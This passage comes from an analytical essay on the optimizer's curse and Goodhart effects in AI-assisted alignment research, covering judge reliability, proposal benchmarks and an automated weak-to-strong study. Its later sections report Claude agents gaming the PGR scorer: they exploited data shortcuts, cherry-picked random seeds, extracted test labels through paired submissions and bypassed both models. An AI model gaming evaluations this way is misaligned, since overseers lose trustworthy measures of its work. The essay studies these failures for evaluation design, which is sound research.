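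If these numbers are wrong, the curse returns. Suppose someone believes that the noise in vague proposals is 0.5 when it is really 2. The top vague proposal then gets a corrected score of 4.0 and wins, although it is still worth 1.0. According to Arbital's article, a search over many options will tend to find any flaws in the assumed averages and variances. People also can't look up the spread of true quality, because they only ever see estimates. According to titotal, the charity evaluator GiveWell doesn't explicitly correct for the curse, partly because of such difficulties. It does apply a multiplier of 0.13 to the estimated benefit of deworming programmes, which rests mostly on follow-ups to one experiment.

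When a benchmark has many questions, correcting for the winner's luck requires no assumptions about true quality. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly draw a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, rank the models again on that sample, and measure how much higher the sample's top model scores there than on the full benchmark. This difference, rescaled for the size of the sample, estimates the winner's luck. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the method lowers the two joint leaders' score of 79.2% by 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The method corrects for luck in which tasks the benchmark contains, so it does not help with a proposal that has only one overall score.

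The simplest remedy is to score the winner again, independently of the score used to select it. The new score is unbiased because luck in the second round played no part in the selection. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions were enough to remove the bias, on average, from a loop's reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. But an unbiased estimate doesn't by itself lead to better choices. When they held back half of the questions to confirm each winner, the final results were no better than with the simple keep-if-better rule.

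### Errors that judges share

Averaging ten judgements of the same proposal cuts the variance of the noise to a tenth if their errors are independent. But judgements from one model tend to be wrong about the same proposals, and averaging does not remove this shared error.

Suppose a single judgement has a noise variance of 1, of which 0.6 is common to every judgement the model makes of that proposal and 0.4 is fresh each time. Averaging ten judgements leaves a noise variance of 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64. Someone who estimates the noise from how much the ten judgements disagree will miss the common part and get only 0.04. For the best of 100 proposals, the average score is then about 3.2. Correcting the score with that estimate lowers it only to 3.1, but the proposal's true quality is about 2.0.

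Using different models as judges helps only partly, because their errors are still correlated. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to judges that compared pairs of chatbot replies. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT, Claude and Grok judges were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their remaining errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Even two copies of one model trained from different random seeds had errors with a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39.

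*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar result for nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong. Both studies used questions with reference answers. Research proposals have none, so shared errors in judging them would be harder to detect.

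With a target like "remove deception", judgements may share an error because they share an interpretation of the target. If a model always takes the phrase to mean "make no false statements", its ten judgements will agree closely, and all of them will overrate a proposal that would train a model to mislead by omission.

Errors shared by all the proposals don't affect their ranking. A judge who scores every proposal one point too high still puts them in the right order, and Smith and Winkler note that the selected option tends to fall short of its estimate by less when the errors of different options are positively correlated.

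### Errors with heavy tails

In the table, more proposals always led to a better winner, but this depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, as in a power law but not a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when only options scoring above a threshold are accepted and the threshold is raised. It proves that the average quality of the accepted options falls back to that of a random option if errors are heavy-tailed, independent of quality, and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. Average quality instead rises without limit if errors are independent of quality, their tail falls faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit.

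If the judge's errors are light-tailed, an extremely high score most likely reflects both high quality and good luck. If they are heavy-tailed, it most likely reflects a single enormous mistake by the judge, in which case the score is no evidence of quality.

A made-up example shows a similar effect at realistic numbers of proposals. Suppose quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier case, but one proposal in 1,000 contains something that makes the judge add 10 points by mistake. Among 10 proposals, this trigger hardly ever appears, and the winner is still worth 1.1 on average. The winner of 100 is worth about 1.6, compared with 1.8 without the trigger. Among 1,000 proposals, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the trigger, and such a proposal almost always wins. The winner is then worth only about 1.0 on average, so the agent would have done better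 to stop at 100.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings. The scores seemed light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. But light tails are not enough if the size of the error depends on quality. In one of their examples, quality is normal with standard deviation 1. The judge makes no errors on options whose quality is below −1 or above 1, but its errors on the rest have a standard deviation of 2. The scores are unbiased at every level of quality. Yet as the threshold for acceptance rises, the average quality of the accepted options approaches but does not exceed 1, because almost all the highest scores come from middling options that the judge overrated. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the middling options, those with a quality close to 1 need the smallest error to pass a high threshold.)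 Proposals could behave like this if excellent and terrible ones are easy to recognise and middling ones are not.

### Proposals written to please the judge

The correction assumes that proposals are random draws from a population with a known average and spread. This assumption fails once an agent has learned what the judge likes. Suppose the agent discovers that mentioning a safety case adds 2 points to any proposal's score, and mentions one every time. The best of 100 proposals now scores 5.5, and a correction based on the old average and spread lowers this to 2.8, but the proposal is still worth 1.8. If only some proposals mention a safety case, selection also gets worse, because a weak proposal that mentions one can outscore a strong one that doesn't.

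Repeated selection inflates the top score even without a deliberate trick. GEPA keeps the versions that score well and builds new ones from them, so its candidates have already gone through selection on the same questions. When GEPA's overstatement was large, Hu and Tang found it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what their formula for a single round predicts. An author and a judge built on the same model may also find the same bad argument convincing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they make the same mistake themselves, and that some judges significantly inflate the accuracy of models from their own provider.

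An agent can also get a higher top score by luck, without improving or disguising anything. If it submits the same method ten times and each score has fresh, normally distributed noise, the best score will on average be about 1.54 noise standard deviations above the method's true quality. For a method that is right 60% of the time on tests of 50 new questions, the standard deviation is about 7 points, so the best of ten scores will average around 71%. In the example where quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, submitting ten different proposals raises the top score by 2.2 and the winner's quality by 1.1. Submitting one average proposal ten times raises the top score by 1.5 without improving quality. On a leaderboard that shows only the best score, resubmission therefore produces about 70% as much apparent progress as trying ten different proposals. Agents in runs by the organisation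 Arcadia Impact did resubmit work in the hope of a lucky score. Averaging all ten scores would remove the bias and cut the noise by about two thirds. Resubmitting gains nothing if the test and the method's answers are the same each time, because there is no fresh noise.

### From the optimizer's curse to Goodhart's Curse

The optimizer's curse is regressional Goodhart as it affects someone who takes the winning score at face value. When noise is the only problem, the fault is in the check, because a judge who made no errors would rank the proposals correctly. A vague target can still make the judge's errors larger.

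Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. An agent that searches hard for a high value of a proxy tends to find places where the proxy exceeds what people really value, whether because of unlucky measurements or mistakes in how people defined the proxy. Arbital's article distinguishes what people truly value, the formal target they give the AI, and the AI's current estimate of that target. Learning more brings the estimate closer to the target, which removes the error caused by noise, but it doesn't bring the target closer to what people value.

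Arbital's article also acknowledges that nobody had yet worked out the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse, and it credits the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant with a case where selection works well. If score and quality are positively correlated and jointly normal, the option with the highest score also has the highest expected quality, and its quality is probably high, as in the table above. A high score gives no such assurance when the target is defined wrongly. If the formal target is "make no false statements", the car dealer's model that leaves out the cracked engine will satisfy it, no matter how many times an accurate judge scores the model.

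## How AI-written research proposals fare when judged and carried out

Nobody can look up how good a research proposal is, but people can test it by carrying it out. A group at Stanford did this with ideas from human researchers and from an AI agent. Experts first rated the ideas, and the group later paid other experts to carry out some of them. After the projects were finished, ratings fell far more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones.

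### Ratings before anyone ran an experiment

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing. Each wrote one idea, on one of seven topics, for a new prompting method (a way of structuring requests so that a language model answers better). An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, of which about 200 remained after the team removed near-duplicates. Claude ranked these in a five-round tournament of pairwise comparisons, and the top ideas formed one group of 49. Si picked a second group of 49 from the agent's ideas by hand. Only 17 ideas appeared in both groups.

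A model rewrote every idea in the same style. Then 79 experts, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 298 reviews with scores from 1 to 10. Novelty averaged 4.84 for the human ideas, 5.64 for the AI ideas Claude picked and 5.81 for the AI ideas Si picked. The AI ideas also scored higher on excitement and slightly lower on feasibility, though the feasibility gap could be due to chance. The human writers probably did not submit their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot.

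These ratings were not very reliable. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into halves, the two halves agreed 56.1% of the time on which ideas belonged in the top and bottom quarters, where guessing would give 50%. The best AI judge matched the reviewers 53.3% of the time. Reviewers' overall scores also correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10).

### Scores after the projects were finished

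In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned ideas from the first study to 43 experts. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI one. The experts each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as datasets but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers, again unaware of each idea's origin, wrote 181 reviews.

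| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | Extra drop for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

All four extra drops are statistically significant. The AI ideas finished below the human ones on every measure, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance. Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the result, since reviewers rated the two groups almost equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

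The early scores also did not reliably predict which ideas within a group would do well. For AI ideas, the correlation between scores before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement. These estimates are rough because they are based on 24 ideas, and the true correlation for effectiveness could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54.

### Lucky winners or persuasive writing

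In its simplest form, the optimizer's curse explains none of the drop. Claude or Si had picked the AI ideas over about 200 others per topic, but the reviewers scored the ideas only afterward, so luck in the selection could not have raised the reviewers' scores.

Chance may have affected the results later, when ideas were drawn for execution. The 24 AI ideas drawn averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the two full AI groups of 49 averaged 5.48 and 5.57. The 19 human ideas drawn averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for their full group. If these differences were pure noise, they would disappear when the ideas were scored again. That would explain 0.7 to 0.8 of the 1.83 points by which the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell beyond the drop for human ideas. The same calculation gives 0.4 to 0.6 points for excitement and almost nothing for novelty.

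Selection could also have done harm if Claude and the reviewers favored the same superficial features. This effect was probably small, because Claude's ranking barely matched the reviewers'. The ideas Si picked by hand also scored only 0.09 higher on expected effectiveness than the ones Claude picked, though they scored 0.5 higher overall.

That leaves roughly a point of the extra drop in effectiveness, and somewhat more in excitement, to be explained by ideas that merely read well. The reviews suggest that this happened partly because some reviewers, scoring ideas before execution, assumed the experiments would succeed. One praised an AI idea for its planned study with native speakers of several languages, but the expert who carried out the idea used an AI judge instead to save time and money. Experts replaced a planned human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas and no human ones, although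 excluding those six does not change the main result. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that does not exist.

This division is only an estimate. Properly separating the effect of selection from that of persuasive writing would require carrying out AI ideas from the bottom of Claude's ranking as well as the top. The ideas also came from a 2024 model and covered only prompting methods, so the drop may be quite different for current models or for alignment research.

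The problem here is mostly with the reviewing, because "effective" is a clear enough target and the reviewers misjudged which ideas met it. Selecting ideas that scored well partly by chance is an example of regressional Goodhart. Including a native-speaker study looks more like causal Goodhart, because it raises a proposal's score without making the method work any better.

### Judges that approve unsound plans

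An automated researcher would normally rely on a model to screen its proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) tests how well models do this, using submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. It keeps 1,099 of 35,209 submissions, excluding those with middling soundness scores and those on which the conference's reviewers disagreed substantially. A model extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results. A plan counts as sound if its experiments could properly test the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false. The benchmark labels 641 plans sound and 458 unsound, based on the reviewers' soundness scores.

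Twelve models judged the plans, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict prompt to reject any plan that was not clearly strong.

| | Unsound plans passed, standard | Sound plans passed, standard | Unsound plans passed, strict | Sound plans passed, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0% | 0% |

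The strict prompt mostly made the models reject more plans. On an even mix of sound and unsound plans, the average model would be right 59% of the time with the standard prompt and 58% with the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 did get better at telling sound plans from unsound ones, while GPT-5.4 rejected every plan.

A strict prompt can still be useful for an agent that writes hundreds of proposals, since it can discard some good ones and have enough left. Suppose only 20% of its proposals are sound. Of those the average model approves, 24% would be sound with the standard prompt and 31% with the strict one, so most approved proposals would still be unsound.

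The conference reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their view of the plans, so Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans without results. With the standard prompt, the models approved 64.8% of the plans that these researchers called unsound. Among the same 327 plans, they approved almost the same share, 65.3%, of those that the conference's labels marked as unsound. The models do detect gross errors. When the team inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound plans, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

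As in the Stanford studies, the target is worded reasonably clearly, but the check fails. These error rates come from plans that nobody wrote to score well with a model, so the rates may be higher when an agent writes plans for that purpose.

### TASTE and the judgement of safety researchers

Soundness is only part of what makes a proposal worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark published in August, tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer.

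The team collected 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's research fellowship, and had Claude work out questions that might have prompted them. The final set had 45 questions, including some the team wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of automated selection, with some human guidance, cut each set of 80 to three. One criterion was similarity to the human-written proposals, which the team used as a proxy for quality.

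Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four of them working on each question. They scored the three proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. This took about ten minutes per proposal.

At first, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only judgements that a researcher was highly confident in after the discussion, which raised agreement with researchers who had not taken part to 68%. They also required the proposals' scores to differ by at least two points, which left 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of these, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. The final benchmark has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

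To estimate human accuracy, the team used scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. These scores favoured the labelled winner 77% of the time. The estimate depends partly on which pairs the cap removed, and other choices would have given between 70% and 82%. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, the scores agreed with the label 83% of the time.

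The 19 models scored 52% on average. The worst scored 41%, and the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%. That top score could be due to chance, since the best of 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would score about 60% on average. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

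When two proposals answered the same question, the models judging them often based their choice on how closely each one answered it, although the instructions told them not to reward this. Fable 5 got 69% of pairs right when the proposals answered different questions and only 31% when they answered the same one. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. When the target is vague, a judge with this habit will favour a proposal that echoes the words "remove deception" over one that would do more to make a model honest.

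### When the experts may be wrong

TASTE measures agreement with experts, but experts can agree and still be wrong. In the Stanford studies, the first reviewers rated the AI ideas well above the human ones on expected effectiveness, but the experiments did not support those ratings. A model that reproduced the ratings exactly would have received a perfect score for agreement and still picked the wrong ideas.

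What an agreement rate implies about researchers' accuracy depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose each pair in TASTE has a right answer and all the researchers are equally accurate. If their errors are independent, 77% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time, because two people agree when both are right or both are wrong (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). A judge who was always right would then match the labels only 87% of the time. Likewise, the initial 53% agreement, though close to chance, would mean 62% accuracy. But if the researchers share a mistaken view of what works, they could reach 77% agreement while being right much less often. The ten researchers came through two AI safety organisations, and one of the ten set 38 of the 92 labels.

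There is evidence that a model trained on past results can beat experts at predicting which research ideas will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) trained a system on pairs of published ideas to predict which had performed better in experiments. The system was right 64.4% of the time on ideas in natural language processing, well ahead of human experts. Frontier models of the time without this training did no better than guessing.

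Because of the confidence filter, the 77% covers only pairs where one researcher saw a clear winner, but a lab also has to choose between proposals when there is no clear winner. Where researchers reported only weak or medium confidence after discussion, agreement was 46% and 42%, no better than chance. The filter may also overstate people's advantage over models, because it keeps the cases that people find easy. Four proposals account for many of the pairs. Without them, the human estimate falls to 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 8.

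Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the target, so more careful reading would not resolve it. Baig and colleagues had a model classify the reasons for 129 disagreements. In 21% of them, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, so "the better proposal" meant different things to them. Another 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or future models would behave, and experiments could settle those. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal.

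An informal trial showed that experts' tastes can differ widely. In December 2025, the team entered their two favourites from 40 AI-written proposals in the selection for Anthropic's fellowship, without telling the selectors that an AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

### What a lab could do

If early scores predict results as poorly as they did in the Stanford studies, a lab should spend less effort ranking proposals and more running short trials. If a judge's scores contain no information, the top-scored proposal out of 100 will on average be no better than one picked at random. Suppose the lab instead picks ten at random and runs a short trial of each, with noise in the results as large as the spread in the proposals' quality. The winner will on average be 1.1 standard deviations better than a typical proposal.

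Agents can already run such trials for some problems. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that turns models' ideas into code and tests them. With two Claude 4.5 models, it got over 90% of ideas running on a task in pre-training, the first stage of building a language model. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), ten rounds of search guided by experimental results found a training recipe that beat a standard method. Reinforcement learning on the results worked less well, because it improved the model's average idea but not its best one. But a short trial of a method to "remove deception" still needs a test for deception, and the trial will miss any deception that the test misses.

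Judges are more useful in the first round of screening if they make different mistakes. A lab could combine a model that has never seen the original question, a researcher, and a system trained on past results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models for this last role, to shortlist ideas before anyone implements them. Simple averaging may not be enough for human judges. In TASTE, averaging two researchers' initial scores barely changed their agreement with outsiders, which stayed at about 57%, while discussion raised it to 68%.

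Finally, a lab can use its own record of finished projects to adjust reviewers' scores for new proposals downward. The AI ideas in the Stanford studies averaged 6.0 for expected effectiveness and 4.1 after execution, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.17. If both sets of scores have a similar spread, an idea that reviewers rate at 8 can be expected to score about 4.5 after execution (4.1 + 0.17 × 2). Even with a correlation of 0.54, the forecast would be only 5.2. A lab building such a record for alignment research would have to carry out some proposals that its judges disliked, or it would never learn how often they reject good ones.

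## Claude agents working on weak-to-strong supervision

Short trials are easiest to run on problems that a computer can score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving one such alignment problem to nine Claude agents. The agents scored far higher than two human researchers had. They also gamed the score in ways the team had not predicted, and one of their leading methods made no clear difference to a production model.

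### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Developers train today's models largely on human judgements of their answers, which works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) point out that a superhuman model might write a million lines of complicated code, and nobody could reliably say whether the code was safe or did what the user wanted. They had no such model to experiment on, so they used a small, weak model in place of the humans and a larger, stronger one in place of the superhuman AI.

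Researchers first train the weak model on correct answers and have it label a new set of examples, some of which it gets wrong. Then they train one copy of the strong model on those labels. Finally, they train another copy on correct labels to see how well the first copy could have done.

The strong model might simply learn to copy the weak one, mistakes included. But it may already know how to do the task from its earlier training, in which case imperfect labels could be enough to show it which task people have in mind. It would then do better than its teacher. Burns and colleagues measure how much better with the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

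PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The student is the strong model trained on weak labels, and the ceiling is the accuracy of a copy trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, then PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A student no better than its teacher gets 0, and one that matches the ceiling gets 1.

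PGR is unstable when the ceiling is barely above the teacher, because it divides by the gap between them. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, report a PGR of 1,537.5% for one model. A student that beats its teacher by 1.23 points gets that score if the ceiling is 0.08 points above the teacher. PGR also depends only on three accuracies, so it is the same whether the student learned from the weak labels or got its answers some other way.

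Burns and colleagues used a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 to train GPT-4, and typically recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks. They usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

They also list two ways the experiment may be easier than the real problem. A future model will probably predict human behaviour very well, so it may copy human mistakes more easily than today's strong models copy the mistakes of weak ones. And today's strong models were trained on a great deal of text by people who can do the tasks, whereas nobody has written superhuman text to train a future model on. So even a method with a perfect, honestly obtained PGR might not work for humans supervising a superhuman AI.

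### Nine agents and two researchers

Wen and colleagues used two small open models, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. They built three tasks with two possible answers each: choosing the chatbot reply that people prefer, judging whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and judging whether a program is correct. Each task had one test set that resembled the training data and one "out-of-distribution" set that differed from it. The out-of-distribution sets came from two other benchmarks for chat, a competition for maths, and harder problems in the same collection for coding.

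Two of the researchers spent seven days on the chat task, tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR was 0.23. If the teacher were at 60% and the ceiling at 80%, as in the example above, that would be an accuracy of 64.6%.

Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same chat task. Each had an isolated workspace, but they shared findings on a forum and code in a common store. The team removed all the correct labels from the workspaces. To test a method, an agent sent its student's predictions to a remote scorer, which returned the PGR, with no limit on submissions. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best PGR was 0.97, or 79.4% accuracy in the example. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

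Many of the methods are recognisable attempts to solve the problem. One, Overlap Density, ranks training examples by how well their weak labels agree with the labels of examples that the strong model internally groups with them, then trains on the top half. It reached a PGR of 0.75. Another, EM Posterior, estimates when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong, corrects its labels using the strong model's predictions, and repeats the process with the newly trained student. It reached a PGR of 0.78.

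The comparison with the two human researchers is lopsided because they tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. *takes on automating alignment*, a blog post, suggests that humans who ran as many experiments could have beaten the agents. That may be true, but agents are useful in large part because they can run so many experiments cheaply. EleutherAI, a research group, also found the problem hard. It studied weak-to-strong training with the same small Qwen model and a different student, and most changes to the basic method did not help.

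### Four ways of gaming the score

The team had tried to make the tasks hard to game. In the coding task, for instance, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every difficulty level so that a model could not do well just by guessing that solutions to hard problems are wrong.

The agents found other shortcuts in the data. On the maths task, the most common answer to a problem is usually right. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that one agent ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model always to choose that answer. On the coding task, the team had collected programs from several language models so that no single model's style would dominate, but this created another shortcut. An agent worked out how to group the programs by the model that had written them, and which groups contained more correct ones. This is causal Goodhart, because the agents raised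 the score in ways that had nothing to do with supervising a stronger model. PGR is useful only if it rises because a method elicits more of the strong model's ability.

In a second kind of gaming, agents relied on luck by trying many random seeds and keeping the model with the best test score. The random seed is a number that fixes arbitrary choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so runs of the same method with different seeds produce slightly different models. In the extreme case, an agent used the best-scoring model to train the next generation, selected the best scorer again, and kept repeating the process.

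This is mainly regressional Goodhart, and dividing by the gap makes it look larger. Suppose the gap is 20 points and test accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 20 seeds will score on average about 1.9 points above the method's typical result, which adds 0.09 to PGR. Some of that may be a real improvement, since some seeds do produce better models, but an agent can only pick those out by using the correct answers. Burns and colleagues tested a similar form of access, choosing when to stop training by checking against the correct answers, and found that it raised PGR by around 5 percentage points on preference data and 15 on language tasks. They called this cheating, because people supervising a superhuman model would have no correct answers to check against.

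Agents also recovered test labels from the scorer. If two submissions differ in a single prediction, the one with the higher PGR has that prediction right. The agents used this to get the answers to the five test examples they were least sure of. On a test with 1,000 questions and a gap of 20 points, five answers could add at most 0.025 to PGR, but an agent could repeat the process. This is adversarial Goodhart, since the agents designed the submissions to extract information from the scorer and learned nothing about training from them. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set the adversarial form aside because the models it studied were too weak for such strategies.

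Finally, agents working on the coding task wrote tests for the programs and ran them to see which programs worked. Although this is ordinarily a sensible way to check code, it misses the intent here because the task stands in for situations where people have no such test, and because it uses neither the weak teacher nor the strong student. Adversarial Goodhart seems the best label, assuming that an agent which bypasses both models is pursuing the score rather than mistaken about what improves supervision. If it thought its job was to label programs, the failure would be causal. The same doubt about motive applies to the agent that ignored the teacher on the maths task, where "causal" describes only how the score rose.

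None of the authors had predicted any of this. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ways to game it. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. Explicit rules might work better. In preliminary experiments for *Aligning Autoresearch*, with other models and tasks, agents rarely gamed the score when their instructions prohibited it.

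Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the gamed entries, so stolen labels alone do not explain the 0.97. But Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods. The optimizer's curse therefore probably inflates the winning score somewhat, even if every step was honest.

Whether the wording or the check was at fault depends on what the target was. Wen and colleagues describe the problem as training a strong model "using only a weaker model's supervision". If that was the target, the check was at fault, because a judge who applied those words literally would reject answers taken from running code, the scorer or the most common solution. If the target was to raise PGR, the same tricks satisfied it, and the mistake was making a ratio of accuracies the goal.

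### Whether the methods work elsewhere

The team had reserved the maths and coding tasks for a test of transfer, partly because those tasks were so easy to game that agents could solve them without using either model's knowledge. Agents had discovered two methods on chat data, which the team applied to maths and coding, allowing changes only to numerical settings.

The best chat method worked on both maths and coding, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that it relies heavily on the strong model's answers before training, which are much weaker on code. The 0.94 is good evidence that at least one method wasn't just a trick for the chat data, since no agent had developed it against the maths scores.

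The team also checked whether the agents were accumulating special tricks, which would suggest overfitting to one dataset. The methods became more complicated early in the run, but later PGR kept rising while complexity hardly changed.

The trial on a production model was less successful. The team applied EM Posterior to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training infrastructure and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as EM Posterior, which had reached 0.78 on chat, so the trial did not directly test the method that scored 0.97.

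Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the first step of EM Posterior, which corrects weak labels using the strong model's own preferences. They obtained these preferences by asking the model to choose between reply A and reply B in a single token. On the production data, the preferences were too slight to correct many labels. They suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, and that letting it reason before choosing might have produced clearer preferences, but they had not tried this. They also conclude more broadly that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models where the agents found them.

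A better question might make the method work if the single-token question was the problem, but it would not if the method depended on a quirk of two small Qwen models. One trial of one method is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and a gain of 0.5 points, which is within the noise, is also compatible with a small real improvement.

Selection alone would produce some of this dependence on particular data. A method's true PGR on the chat task depends partly on how good the method is in general and partly on how well it happens to suit that task, and choosing the highest score favours both. If the two parts vary equally from method to method, then on average half of the winner's lead will be specific to the chat data, and a larger test set of the same kind won't reduce that half. If the agents had instead maximised their average score over three unrelated tasks, the specific part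 would have had a third of the variance, and three quarters of the lead would carry over to a new task. Wen and colleagues similarly recommend that agents work on several domains and datasets at once, and that their methods then be tested on entirely new ones.

On maths and coding, shortcut-based methods passed even the out-of-distribution test sets, which were meant to catch methods that work only on familiar data. This is probably because those sets changed the difficulty or source of the problems but left the shortcuts in place. For example, if the most common answer to a competition problem is usually right, a method that always chooses it will pass. Catching such a method requires a test where the shortcut no longer predicts the correct answer, and someone has to suspect the shortcut before they can build that test.

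A test on separately collected data can catch more. Le and colleagues trained models on one set of human preferences and tested them on others that different teams had collected using different methods. The model with the PGR of 1,537.5% did worse than its weak teacher on one of these other sets. The chat task used by Wen and colleagues had this kind of test, since its second test set came from other benchmarks. However, the agents' scores included results on that set, so the agents could select for good results on it. In the later study of ten faults, Anthropic hid the held-out benchmark from the agents altogether.

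Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, especially metrics that agents can optimise for a long time without overfitting. Their results support this for problems that have a score. Nine agents reached 0.97, close to the metric's maximum, in five days, but judging what that score meant required new datasets, a production trial and an inspection of the methods. Bowkis and colleagues cite the study as an example of an early stage of automation, in which agents optimise the metric and people still have to judge whether the gain is real. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have. They expect this checking to become harder if agents learn only from scores, because agents would then not be rewarded for ideas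 that people can follow.

### Loose directions and a fixed score

Vague instructions had little to do with these failures, and in one respect they helped. In the main run, the team gave each agent a different starting direction. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes the team calling these directions "very ambiguous and short". One example was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which means drawing out a model's knowledge without labels. For comparison, the team ran nine more agents with no assigned directions. They soon converged on a few similar ideas, such as training the strong model on its own predictions. Their best PGR was almost triple the human baseline, or a little under 0.7, compared with 0.97 for the agents with directions.

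More detailed instructions made the agents' results worse. In development runs, the team had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance for the agents to carry out. Many of the ideas clustered around the same few approaches, and many that sounded principled did not work. Agents assigned such an idea kept spending computing time on it, when they would otherwise have changed direction after the first bad result. A fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing also hurt, because it pushed agents into full experiments before they had run a small test of the assumption behind an idea. These findings come from development logs rather than a full-scale comparison, but they agree with the results of the main run.

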